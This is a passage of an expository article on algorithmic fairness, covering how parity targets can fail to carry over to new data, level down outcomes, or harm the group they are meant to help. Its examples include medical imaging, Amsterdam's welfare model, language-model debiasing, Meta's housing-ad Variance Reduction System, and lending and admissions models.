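A model that reaches parity on new patients from the same hospital may still lose it at another hospital. Yang and colleagues tested their Boston networks on X-rays from five other collections, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere ranged from 0.98 to −0.50. It was negative in five combinations,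 meaning that the fairer networks in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and positive but weak in three more.

One network, trained at Stanford to identify X-rays without disease, wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate. When the same network was tested on the Boston X-rays, that error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 for women. On average, choosing networks whose internal representations held the least information about patients' demographics led to fairer results on new data than choosing those with the smallest gap on the original data.

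Amsterdam had the same problem with live cases. The city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and in 2025 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published an analysis of its results. The city's fairness target was for the share of people wrongly flagged to be the same in every group. In tests on recent applications, the first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data, and most of that difference disappeared. Before the pilot, the city stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

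From June to August 2023, the city used the model on all incoming applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of recipients, so the cutoff was probably too low. That could explain the extra investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The city shelved the project that November.

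Smart Check was a small, interpretable model with 15 inputs, so parity can fail to carry over even in small models. The evidence is limited because the city ran the analyses itself, released only totals, and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

### Language models

Research on language models has mostly measured bias in what they write about groups. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four debiasing techniques on ten models with one to seven billion parameters. Their benchmark, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence about a person and three continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something irrelevant. The stereotype score S is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotype likelier than its opposite, and 50 is ideal. The coherence score L is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful continuation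 to the irrelevant one. The combined score is

L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A model that chooses at random gets a perfect stereotype score, just as a random classifier has equal error rates across groups. The coherence term is meant to detect such models.

Each of the 160 runs targeted one kind of bias (gender, race, religion or profession). The combined score for the targeted kind improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, while the score for untargeted kinds got significantly worse in 31.5% of tests. Average coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost the most. One of the three largest reductions in stereotyping outside the targeted category came with a drop of more than 20% in coherence. A less coherent model is presumably worse for all its users, but the study did not measure how well the models served different groups, so it does not directly demonstrate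 leveling down.

A model can also look less biased by using gendered words less often. Suppose it gives "he" a 6% chance of being the next word and "she" 2%. It could move both to 4%, or it could cut them to 0.6% and 0.2%, which makes both words rarer but keeps the 3-to-1 ratio. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) checked for such avoidance in a model trained with a fairness penalty. The model had evened out the probabilities and also used gendered words less than before, so avoidance alone probably does not explain its better bias score.

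The damage depends heavily on the technique. In *Fairness Mediator* (2025), retraining four models on text with the group terms swapped reduced their accuracy on a general knowledge test by 1.83% on average. A narrower method, which changed internal activity only where it was disproportionately associated with social groups, reduced accuracy almost not at all. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), researchers removed gender stereotypes from language models and then used the models to make predictions about people. This could shrink differences between groups without a significant loss of accuracy, though the benefit varied with the model and how they used it.

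### When the worse-off group gains

The best evidence that fair training can help the disadvantaged group comes from tabular data, meaning records with columns such as income and age. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight fairness methods on 44 prediction tasks. The disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose by a large amount in 22% to 88% of tasks, depending on the method, and the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 25% to 63%. This fits the account of Zietlow and colleagues. Models for such data usually still make errors on their training examples, which a fairness method can move from one group to the other.

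Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum, but their follow-up suggests that much of the advantaged group's loss was unnecessary. When they applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group, that group still gained, the advantaged group kept its rates, and overall accuracy was about the same. The total share of people selected averaged only one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to both groups. An institution able to make those extra selections would be leveling down if it used the method on both groups.

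Large networks can also benefit if training leaves some error for the penalty to act on. Veldanda and colleagues made MinDiff effective again by stopping training early, by limiting the size of the network's parameters, or by "flooding", which reverses the training step whenever the ordinary loss falls below a set level. With these additions, large networks became fairer than small ones.

Zietlow and colleagues were most successful when they split the photos into four groups, by gender and by whether the person had the feature. Accuracy for men who have a feature is the same as recall for men, so the adaptive method now took missed cases into account. With 160,000 training photos, accuracy in the worst-off of the four groups rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the recall gap between men and women fell from 22 points to 12. Overall accuracy dropped by 1.6 points, so other groups did worse. Adding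 synthetic photos without targeting the worst-off group had almost no effect on that group.

In other cases the model learned its task better. *mFARM* (2025) tested language models on clinical decisions and found that many gave nearly every patient the same answer, which treats groups equally but is useless to all of them. After a little more training on the task, every model became more accurate, and fairness across the models held steady or improved. One model's accuracy in emergency triage rose from 49% to 74%.

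## How Meta's housing ads became more balanced but reached fewer people

In January 2023, under a settlement with the US government, Meta began adjusting the delivery of its housing ads to balance their audiences by sex and race. Outsiders can seldom measure what a parity target does inside a commercial system, but anyone can buy an ad on Facebook and see how many people it reached. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system by buying ads. Ads that went through it had more balanced audiences but reached about 10% fewer people for the same money.

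### The settlement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget, and Meta's software selects who in that audience sees the ad. The software prioritizes people it predicts will respond, so most viewers can be of one sex or race even when the advertiser's choices were neutral. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues first separated this effect from advertisers' choices in 2019 by running pairs of ads with the same targeting.

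The US housing department filed a complaint about Meta's housing ads in 2018, and the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022. It alleged that Meta deliberately classified users by traits such as race and that its algorithms affected groups differently. The two sides settled at once. Under the *Settlement Agreement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054, and stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. Meta also announced on its developer blog that it would withdraw the tool for job and credit ads (Cormican, 2022, *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*).

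In the settlement, Meta also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. It later applied the system to job and credit ads as well, although the settlement did not require this.

### How the system measures and corrects imbalance

The system compares two sets of percentages. The first describes the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The second describes the impressions of the ad in question, where an impression is one display of an ad to one person. For each group g:

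eligible ratio E(g) = ads of all kinds shown to eligible members of g in the past 30 days ÷ ads of all kinds shown to the whole eligible audience

delivery ratio D(g) = this ad's impressions shown to g ÷ this ad's total impressions

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |E(g) − D(g)|

"Variance" here means roughly the smallest share of impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to make the two sets of percentages match, not the usual statistical measure. Meta calculates it once for sex, with two groups, and once for race, with four (Black, Hispanic, white and other).

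Because the eligible ratio counts ads rather than people, a group that uses Facebook more gets a larger target share. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men fit an apartment ad's targeting, and over the past month the women saw 60,000 ads and the men 40,000. The target is then 60% women and 40% men. If the apartment ad gets 900 impressions among women and 300 among men, its delivery ratios are 75% and 25%, and the variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 15%. Meta could bring it to zero in several ways:

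| Change | Women | Men | Total impressions | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 15% |
| Move 180 impressions from women to men | 720 | 480 | 1,200 | 0% |
| Show the ad more often to men | 900 | 600 | 1,500 | 0% |
| Show the ad less often to women | 450 | 300 | 750 | 0% |

The last row shows leveling down, because women lose half their impressions and men gain none. The formula scores it the same as the other two changes.

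Meta makes the correction through the auctions in which it sells ad space. Each time a space opens up, ads compete for it, and the one with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will click, or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Meta usually sets the bid itself, within the advertiser's budget. Suppose the apartment ad bids 10, has a quality score of 0.1, and faces a rival with a total value of 0.35. Meta predicts a 3% chance that a certain woman will click and a 2% chance that a certain man will. The ad's total value is 0.4 for her and 0.3 for him, so only she sees it.

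The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid. If it raises the bid for the man by half, the total value rises to 0.4 and he sees the ad. If it halves the bid for the woman, the total value falls to 0.25 and she no longer sees it.

The part of the system that chooses between raising and lowering a bid receives the ad's latest variance and a numerical summary of the person, but not the person's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment is more likely to reduce the variance. To measure the variance, Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surname and zip code. It also adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy. Advertisers see neither the adjustments nor their effect on the price.

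### What Meta had to achieve

The targets specify what share of housing ads must stay within a given variance. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set them out in three steps in a letter to the court, and the last step took effect at the end of 2023. The table compares those final targets with the results for January to April 2024 in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Variance limit | Ads with over 1,000 impressions: required | Achieved | Ads with at least 300 impressions: required | Achieved |
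|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 90.2% | 94.2% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 78.3% | 84.2% |
| Race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Race, 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% | 59.5% |

Guidehouse is the outside reviewer that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. It also tested Meta's method on synthetic data. But Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse received no information on costs and ran no test ads. Guidehouse would not have learned from these checks if the system had made it more expensive to reach people.

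### Why more balance need not mean more viewers

The settlement counts only impressions, the number of times an ad is shown, and not reach, the number of different people who see it. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the target is an even split, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women have learned of the opportunity.

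The targets also count every ad equally once it passes the minimum number of impressions. Up to 19% of the larger ads can exceed the 10% limit for race, and nothing in the settlement prevents Meta from choosing the biggest campaigns as the exceptions. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers analyzed about 33,000 political ads from Meta's public library, with 1.3 billion total impressions. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of those impressions. This calculation uses political ads as a proxy for housing ads to estimate what the rules permit, and it isn't evidence that Meta has excluded large campaigns.

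Finally, the settlement has no rule against reducing the total number of impressions. In 2024, Baumann and three co-authors had already found in simulations of simplified ad markets that fairness rules could level down unless the platform also kept total impressions from falling. The next step was to find out whether this happened with real ads.

### The test with paired ads

Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which turned on the Variance Reduction System, and once without the label. Meta may reject a real housing ad that lacks the label, so they instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They expected Meta to show the hair product mostly to Black women and golf mostly to white men, and earlier research had found bias in the delivery of the university ads.

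The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina's public voter records. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta reports where an ad's viewers live but not their race. For the tests on race, they therefore took Black voters only from some parts of the state and white voters only from the others, so they could infer a viewer's race from location.

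Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average. There were 36 pairs, since each of the six ads was tested for both race and sex, and each test was run three times on different audiences.

The system reduced racial imbalance. In all 18 pairs that tested race, racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. There was less sex imbalance to correct, since variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 ads without the system.

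These figures depend on an estimate of the eligible ratios, because only Meta knows the true ones. The researchers used the average delivery ratios of the ads that went through the system, which were 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% male and 55% female. This is somewhat circular, since ads will tend to look balanced when compared with their own average. However, the researchers also checked the audiences Meta had matched to real accounts, which were 43% Black and 45% male, so a baseline independent of the system's results would have been almost the same.

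Across all 36 pairs, the ads with the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached was 12.02% higher. These are largely the same finding, because an ad that reaches 9.82% fewer people on the same budget costs about 11% more per person.

In four of its six pairs, the hair product ad reached fewer people in both groups being compared. This happened in all three tests by sex and one of the three by race. In a fifth pair, one group's reach fell substantially without a matching gain for the other. These results include a correction that Imana and colleagues made to their figures for men after publication.

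Here the system had to reduce the shares of Black viewers and women, who would otherwise have been overrepresented in the ad's audience, so the group meant to benefit was not a historically disadvantaged one. The system treats all departures from the eligible ratios alike, and for a job or housing ad it could have to raise those shares instead.

### How both groups can lose

The public programs that Rodolfa and colleagues studied had a fixed number of places, so any place one group lost went to the other. A fixed advertising budget doesn't guarantee this, because the number of people it reaches depends on the price of ads.

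Part of the fall in reach could come from moving money toward people who cost more to reach. Total reach would drop, but the ad would still reach more people in that group. For both groups to lose reach when spending stays the same, the cost per person must rise in at least one of them. Higher bids might raise it if the advertiser pays more for people the ad would have reached anyway, and showing the ad repeatedly to the same people would also raise it. Imana and colleagues conclude that the system achieves balance by making impressions scarcer and therefore more expensive, but they couldn't trace the process directly because Meta does not disclose the bids.

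Another company's ad can presumably fill the space. The people who lose out are the advertiser, who reaches fewer people for $20, and anyone who misses an ad they would have wanted to see. Higher prices could also drive some advertisers away. Imana and colleagues cite work by Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier showing that fairness constraints in such markets can discourage advertisers from taking part.

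How far the 10% figure applies to real housing ads is uncertain. The system took a few hours to start working, which is a large part of a one-day campaign, and the figure could be higher or lower in campaigns that run for weeks on bigger budgets. Several of the ads were also ones that Meta was likely to deliver unevenly, so the system may have had more to correct than usual. The two ads in each pair went to different audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, and may therefore have faced different competition. Repeating each test three times reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. The experiment also measures the effect of the housing label, not of the system alone, and the label could change delivery in other ways that outsiders can't see.

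The choice of label made a large difference. Imana and colleagues reran the hair product ad with the job and credit labels, which should also turn the system on. Black users received 55% to 60% of the impressions, compared with 60% to 65% without a label and 43% to 44% with the housing label. Variance stayed above 10%. Meta had no legally binding targets for jobs and credit, and its voluntary correction was much weaker in this test.

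### Splitting the budget instead

The loss of reach might be worth accepting if balance always required it, so Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method. They divided the $20 into four budgets of $5 and ran separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, again in 36 pairs.

The split campaigns reached more Black people, more white people, more women and more men in the vast majority of comparisons, and at a lower cost per person. Gelauff, Goel and colleagues had developed and tested a more sophisticated version of the method before the settlement.

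This is good evidence that Meta's system was not reaching as many people as it could with each budget. It doesn't fully establish that the loss was unnecessary, because the results cover reach and cost but not variance. The researchers acknowledge that an equal budget buys fewer impressions for a group that costs more to reach. If the split campaigns were less balanced than the ones that used Meta's system, some of their extra reach may have come from giving up balance. Settling the question would require comparing the two methods at the same level of variance.

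The method would also be harder to use in practice than to test. Many advertisers don't know the race or sex of their audience, and Meta's *Special Ad Categories* rules don't let housing advertisers select viewers by gender. So Meta would probably have to split the budgets itself, using the same estimates of race that it uses to measure variance. That might be legally awkward, since the government objected in its original complaint to Meta classifying users by protected traits. The existing system at least makes its bidding decisions without receiving data on any individual's race or sex.

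Imana and colleagues also suggest less drastic changes. The settlement could have measured reach instead of impressions and set separate targets for large and small campaigns. Meta could also change its pricing so that it pays part of the cost of balancing an audience.

### After the settlement's term

The U.S. Department of Justice gave June 27, 2026, as the end date of the four-year settlement. Unless the two sides extended it, Meta's legal duty to run the system and the court's power to enforce that duty ended that day. The government permanently gave up the Fair Housing Act claims it already had in June 2022 over the allegations in its complaint, but its promise not to file new lawsuits related to those allegations lasted only as long as the settlement.

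Ending the settlement would not require Meta to switch the system off. Meta's advertiser rules, last updated in May 2026, still require advertisers to label housing ads and still restrict whom they can target. The rules don't mention the Variance Reduction System, so they don't show whether Meta still adjusts who sees those ads.

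## When the target misjudges who is worse off

Meta's formula for balancing an ad's audience did not account for how much the ad was worth to the people who saw it. Parity targets in general compare groups by a single rate and treat the group with the lower rate as worse off. If that group actually benefits more than the other, the target can immediately take something from the group that is really disadvantaged, before any delayed harm such as a loan default occurs.

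### How equal opportunity can cut the disadvantaged group's loans

Suppose again that a bank gains 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so a loan is profitable on average if the chance of repayment is above 0.8. This time each group has 100 applicants of two kinds.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger applicants | 20, with a 90% chance of repaying | 50, with a 90% chance of repaying |
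| Weaker applicants | 80, with a 10% chance of repaying | 50, with a 60% chance of repaying |
| Applicants who would repay | 18 + 8 = 26 | 45 + 30 = 75 |
| Approved without a target | 20 | 50 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 18/26 = 69% | 45/75 = 60% |

The bank approves only the stronger applicants. Group A gets less than half as many loans as group B, yet it has the higher true positive rate, because most of its rejected applicants would have defaulted. The bank approves 18 of group A's 26 would-be repayers (69%) and 45 of group B's 75 (60%). Under equal opportunity, group B therefore counts as worse off, by 9 percentage points.

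The bank can close this gap by raising group B's true positive rate or lowering group A's. Each extra loan to a weaker applicant in group B raises that group's rate by 0.8 points and loses the bank 1, or 1.25 per point. Each loan it refuses to a stronger applicant in group A lowers that group's rate by 3.5 points and costs the bank 0.5, or about 0.14 per point. It therefore closes the whole gap by lowering group A's rate, and group B gains nothing. The bank gives each stronger applicant in group A an 87% chance of a loan, which cuts approvals there from 20 to about 17.3 and the true positive rate to 60%. Its profit falls from 35 to 33.7, whereas raising group B's rate would have cost 11.5.

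A defender of equal opportunity could reply that creditworthy applicants did fare worse in group B, because the bank turned away 40% of those who would have repaid, compared with 31% in group A. That is a reasonable defense of the diagnosis, but not of the remedy, which does nothing for those applicants in group B. By equal opportunity's own standard, the remedy levels down the better-off group, group A. If welfare means access to loans, group A had less to begin with and the remedy leaves it with even less.

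Demographic parity ranks the groups correctly here, but it doesn't help group A either. Raising the common approval rate above 20% would mean lending to people in group A with a 10% chance of repaying. The bank would lose an expected 3.5 on each of those loans and earn only 0.5 on each matching loan in group B, so it prefers to hold both groups at 20%. Group A still gets 20 loans, while group B gets 30 fewer than before.

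A corollary in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* gives the general condition for the reversal. If an unconstrained bank approves a smaller share of group A than of group B but a larger share of group A's would-be repayers, equal opportunity lowers group A's approvals and demographic parity does not. The cause is inequality within group A. When a group has a few strong applicants and many very weak ones, most of its would-be repayers are strong applicants whom the bank approves anyway. A group with many middling applicants has more would-be repayers just below the cutoff.

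This can happen even when group B has better scores throughout, as it does in the table. In one version of the paper's example, the bank approves 80% of group A and 90% of group B, and the true positive rates are 95% and 94%, respectively.

Under the corollary, group A's approvals strictly fall, but they may stay the same when applicants bunch at a few scores, as in the table. If group A made up more than about 90% of all applicants, cutting its loans would cost the bank more than adding loans in group B, so the bank would raise group B's approval rate and leave group A's unchanged.

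How often the reversal happens in practice is a separate question. In the paper's simulation with American credit scores, equal opportunity seems unlikely to have cut Black borrowers' loans by much, because the expected changes in their scores were similar to those under profit maximization. Demographic parity can also misidentify the worse-off group, as it would have in the health-care case, where the sicker group already had the higher selection rate.

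### Assumed and underlying benefits

Ben-Porat and colleagues built a general model of this problem. It has a bank that maximizes profit, a regulator that imposes a fairness rule, and borrowers who may value the same loan differently, perhaps because some of them have other ways to raise money. The underlying utility, v, is what a loan is really worth to a given person. The regulator can't observe it and has to work with an assumed utility, u. A rejected applicant gets zero under both. A group's welfare is the average, over all its members, of the chance of approval multiplied by the utility of the loan:

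W(group) = average of (chance of approval × utility of the loan)

The regulator requires the two groups' welfare, calculated with u, to be equal. Ben-Porat and colleagues call this a welfare-equalizing constraint. Familiar targets are special cases of it that differ only in the assumed utility:

| Target | Assumed utility of a loan |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1 for every borrower |
| Equal opportunity | 1 ÷ (share of the group who would repay) for a borrower who repays, 0 for one who defaults |
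| Equal opportunity adjusted for loan size | In proportion to the amount borrowed for a borrower who repays, 0 for one who defaults |

The division in the second row scales each group's highest possible welfare to 1. In the loan example, a repaid loan is then worth 1/0.26, or about 3.8, in group A and 1/0.75, or about 1.3, in group B. Under equal opportunity, a repaid loan therefore counts nearly three times as much in group A, which is why the group with fewer loans appears better off.

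The paper demonstrates the harm with a similar case. A bank approves two thirds of one group and one third of a second group, including everyone in the second group who would repay. If every loan is worth the same to its recipient, the second group is disadvantaged. A regulator who imposes equal opportunity assumes otherwise, and the bank responds by cutting the second group's approval rate from 33% to 29% while leaving the first group's rate unchanged.

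The paper's main theorem shows that the constraint never harms the disadvantaged group if the assumed and underlying utilities agree on which group that is. The most profit the bank can make from each group rises with that group's assumed welfare up to a peak, at the level the bank would choose without the constraint, and then falls. The constraint requires one welfare level for both groups. Below both peaks the bank would earn more by raising the level, and above both it would earn more by lowering it, so the best common level lies between them. The group with the lower assumed welfare therefore moves up to that level, and the other moves down.

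Ben-Porat and colleagues show that nobody in the group that moves up loses a loan they would otherwise have had. If loans are beneficial on average, that group's real welfare therefore can't fall, whatever the details of v. When the disadvantaged group under u is not the one under v, the same reasoning applies in reverse, and the group that is really worse off either loses welfare or stays where it was.

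A regulator therefore needs only to rank the two groups correctly, not to measure anyone's utility precisely. The paper also shows that if every person's real utility is within a factor α of the assumed one, in either direction, the ranking is correct as long as the groups' assumed welfare differs by more than a factor of α². In the loan example, demographic parity puts group B's welfare at 2.5 times group A's, so its ranking would hold if the assumed utilities were off by a factor of up to about 1.58. Equal opportunity puts the groups only 15% apart, which allows a factor of only about 1.07. Even that holds only if a loan is worth exactly nothing to someone who defaults, because equal opportunity assumes a value of zero for defaulters, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

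### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem's "never harms" guarantee holds even when the disadvantaged group gains nothing. In the loan example, demographic parity met the theorem's conditions, but group A kept the same 20 loans while group B lost 30. The theorem protects the disadvantaged group from leveling down, but it does not protect the other group.

The guarantee also requires that loans benefit every kind of applicant on average. Ben-Porat and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that no rational person applies for a loan they expect to regret. The main theorem can fail when utilities are negative, although they remark that their results would be unchanged. In the earlier worked example, where group A's repayment chances were spread evenly from 0 to 1, demographic parity gave the group 120 extra loans at an average repayment chance of 74%. Suppose a borrower gains 1 by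 repaying and loses 3.5 by defaulting. Each extra loan is then worth −0.17 on average, and the group's total welfare drops from 110 to about 90. Group A is disadvantaged under both utilities, yet the constraint harms it. Borrowers who overestimate their chances of repaying could easily be in this position.

"Disadvantaged" also has a narrow meaning in the model, referring only to what each group gets from this bank's loans, not to how well off people were beforehand. A poor group that receives many loans counts as advantaged, and a target that takes loans away from it would pass the theorem's test.

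Finally, the bank must be free to use a different rule for each group. If it has to ignore group membership, it may lend to nobody in either group. Ben-Porat and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Doleac and Hansen of American "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. The policies were meant to help minorities who faced discrimination, but the study found they reduced those groups' chances of getting a job.

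### One boundary for both groups

In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen study a classifier that applies the same rule to everyone. They first ask how much weight any set of decisions implicitly gives to each person's benefit. Suppose a planner divides a good among people to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. At the best division, a person's weight multiplied by their gain from a little more of the good must be the same for everyone, since otherwise the planner would move some of it to someone else. So if a little more would help one person twice as much as another, the division is optimal only if the planner gives the first person half the second's weight. An institution could use this reasoning to infer the weights its classifier's decisions imply, and ask whether it is willing to defend them.

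The classifier in their main analysis is a support vector machine. It draws a straight boundary through the data and labels people positive on one side and negative on the other. Training looks for a boundary that puts as many people as possible on the correct side, at least a set distance away, which is called the margin. Hu and Chen add a limit on the covariance between group membership and a person's score, meaning their signed distance from the boundary. With q as one group's share of the data, the limit works out to

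q(1 − q) × |difference between the groups' average scores| ≤ ε

Each group's welfare is the share of its members with a positive label. The third party is the institution training the model, which wants the lowest training loss. Hu and Chen then track all three as ε shrinks, and they reach two results about outcomes that are Pareto dominated:

- In the weak result, a slightly stricter limit moves the boundary without changing anyone's label. The institution's loss goes up, and both groups are exactly as well off as before.
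- In the strong result, the stricter limit also turns someone's positive label into a negative one, with no change in the other direction. That person's group loses, the institution loses, and nobody gains.

They conclude that anyone who always prefers the classifier with the stricter limit will sometimes choose an outcome that is worse for someone and better for no one. They tested this on the Adult data, with men and women as the groups. The limit began to affect the classifier at an ε of about 0.175. As they tightened it, the share of each group with a positive label didn't move steadily in one direction, and at several settings a looser classifier Pareto dominated a stricter one.

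The weak result depends on using average scores as a stand-in for the selection rate. If nobody's label changes, the gap in selection rates doesn't change either, so the stricter classifier is fairer only when measured by average scores. If the limit applied to the actual gap, tightening it slightly would either change someone's label or have no effect, even on the institution. Only the institution is worse off under the weak result, and its loss is a mathematical quantity used in training, not money. Someone who cares only about the two groups could object to the result only because the target has achieved nothing.

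The strong result matters more, but its derivation has a gap. Hu and Chen track each person using a weight from the training calculation. This weight reaches its maximum if the person is on the wrong side of the boundary, but also if they are on the correct side and inside the margin. Hu and Chen count both groups as mislabeled, although people on the correct side have the correct label. The points where they say labels flip are actually points where someone enters or leaves the margin.

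The weak result still holds despite this problem, because the boundary can nearly always move a little without crossing anyone. The strong result is still possible, since the boundary may well cross someone who loses a positive label before it crosses anyone who gains one, but the paper's formula doesn't show when that happens. The curves for the Adult data are also doubtful if they come from the algorithm printed in the paper, which would count some people with correct positive labels as rejected.

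The paper describes the strong result as making every group worse off. One changed label harms only one group, so both groups lose only if the boundary moves past someone in each. That can happen here because the groups share a boundary. Liang and colleagues' example of a group-skewed score also involved a single rule for both groups. In Ben-Porat and colleagues' model, by contrast, the bank sets a separate rule for each group, and the group with the lower assumed welfare can't end up with fewer loans.

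To check whether its classifier is dominated, an institution could in principle list every set of labels that a straight boundary can produce. Hu and Chen provide an algorithm for this, but its running time grows in proportion to d × nᵈ for n people and d features. With 1,000 people and ten features, that is about 10³¹ steps, so the method is practical only for very small problems.

### Fairness definitions based on cause and effect

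Some researchers have tried to improve on parity targets by defining fairness in terms of cause and effect. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, found that most of these definitions nearly always lead to dominated policies as well. Their running example is a college with a limited number of places. The people with a stake in its decisions all value admitting an applicant at

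chance of graduating if admitted + λ if the applicant belongs to the target group

where λ is zero or more and expresses how much a person cares about diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if some other policy that fits within the college's places is better for every value of λ.

One definition, counterfactual equalized odds, requires the college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. For loans, the first requirement is equal opportunity, and the second is an equal false positive rate.

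Suppose both apply in the loan example, and the bank keeps its 50 approvals in group B, which go to 60% of the would-be repayers and 20% of the would-be defaulters there. To match both percentages in group A, the bank has to reject about 4 of the 20 stronger applicants and approve about 15 of the 80 weaker ones. Anyone who values repaid loans, however much they also care about loans to group A, would rather approve the 4 rejected stronger applicants in place of 4 of the weaker ones.

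The general proof relies on the fact that only policies with a cutoff for each group can avoid being dominated. Requiring equal admission rates among future graduates ties one group's cutoff to the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. At most one policy remains, and it would also have to equalize admission rates among applicants who wouldn't graduate. It could do so only by coincidence, and a slight change in the applicant pool would make the rates unequal. Nilforoshan and colleagues extend the result to ordinary equalized odds, the non-causal version of this definition. The argument depends on both equal-rate requirements, so it doesn't apply to equal opportunity or demographic parity alone, which a college can satisfy with cutoffs.

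Other definitions limit how much race itself may influence a decision. Race may affect a student's test score through their schooling, for example. Path-specific fairness prohibits race from influencing the decision through any route the institution considers illegitimate. In the college example, where the college knows only each applicant's race and test score, a strict version forces it to admit students by lottery.

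Under this rule, an applicant's chance of admission must equal the average chance of the people they might have been if their race had been different along the prohibited route. The applicant with the highest chance can match that average only if everyone in it has the same highest chance. If any score could have become any other, the average covers everyone in the other racial group, so that whole group must have the highest chance. The chance of each remaining applicant in the first group must equal the average for that group, so it must be the highest chance too.

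If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection to race, it could admit people by age but still not by test score. This result depends on race affecting some people's scores more than others'. If race shifted every score by the same number of points, the college could satisfy the rule by using two cutoffs separated by that number of points.

Nilforoshan and colleagues also simulated 100,000 applicants, among whom the target group had fewer educational opportunities and lower average scores. For each causal definition, they calculated the best policy that satisfied it, with λ set at one quarter. In every case, another policy with the same number of places produced more graduates and admitted more people from the target group. This included counterfactual predictive parity, a less demanding definition under which the same share of each group's rejected applicants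 would have graduated. In general, a college can satisfy this definition without adopting a dominated policy, but not in the common situation where the target group has the lower average graduation rate and the two groups' chances of graduating follow similarly shaped distributions.

The theorem shows that domination is nearly universal, but not how much anyone loses. For some applicant pools, the better policy might produce only a handful of extra graduates. The proof also assumes that the college meets the definition exactly. Fairness software usually allows some tolerance, and with it a policy with two cutoffs might pass. If many applicants are tied in value, more policies can avoid domination.

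The result also depends on whose preferences count. The stakeholders disagree about diversity but agree on how to rank applicants within each group, and they care only about who graduates and who gets in. They don't include anyone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect admission through unequal schooling. They also don't include the applicants, some of whom would prefer the lottery because it gives a student with a low test score the same chance as everyone else.

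## How equal lending rates can lower a group's credit scores

A fairness target can hurt group A by reducing the loans it gets, but also by pushing the bank to lend it too much. Defaulting lowers a borrower's credit score, and enough defaults can lower the group's average. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues worked out when this happens, using a model of two groups in a single round of lending.

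### The one-step model

Each person in the model has a score x, such as a credit score, and π(x) is the share of a group with that score. The score determines the person's chance of repaying, ρ(x), in the same way for both groups. The bank chooses τ(x), the probability that it approves someone with score x. A loan at that score brings the bank an expected profit of u(x) and changes the borrower's score by Δ(x) on average:

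u(x) = profit if repaid × ρ(x) − loss on default × (1 − ρ(x))

Δ(x) = points gained if repaid × ρ(x) − points lost on default × (1 − ρ(x))

The change in the group's average score is then

Δμ = sum over all scores of π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

The bank picks the most profitable policy that its fairness target allows, without considering Δμ, the average change in the group's credit scores. That average includes refused applicants, who each contribute zero because the model assumes their scores don't change.

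A policy causes active harm if Δμ is negative, meaning that the group's average score falls. It causes relative harm if Δμ is smaller than it would be under the bank's most profitable policy with no target. A group can therefore suffer relative harm even if its average score rises.

### The outcome curve

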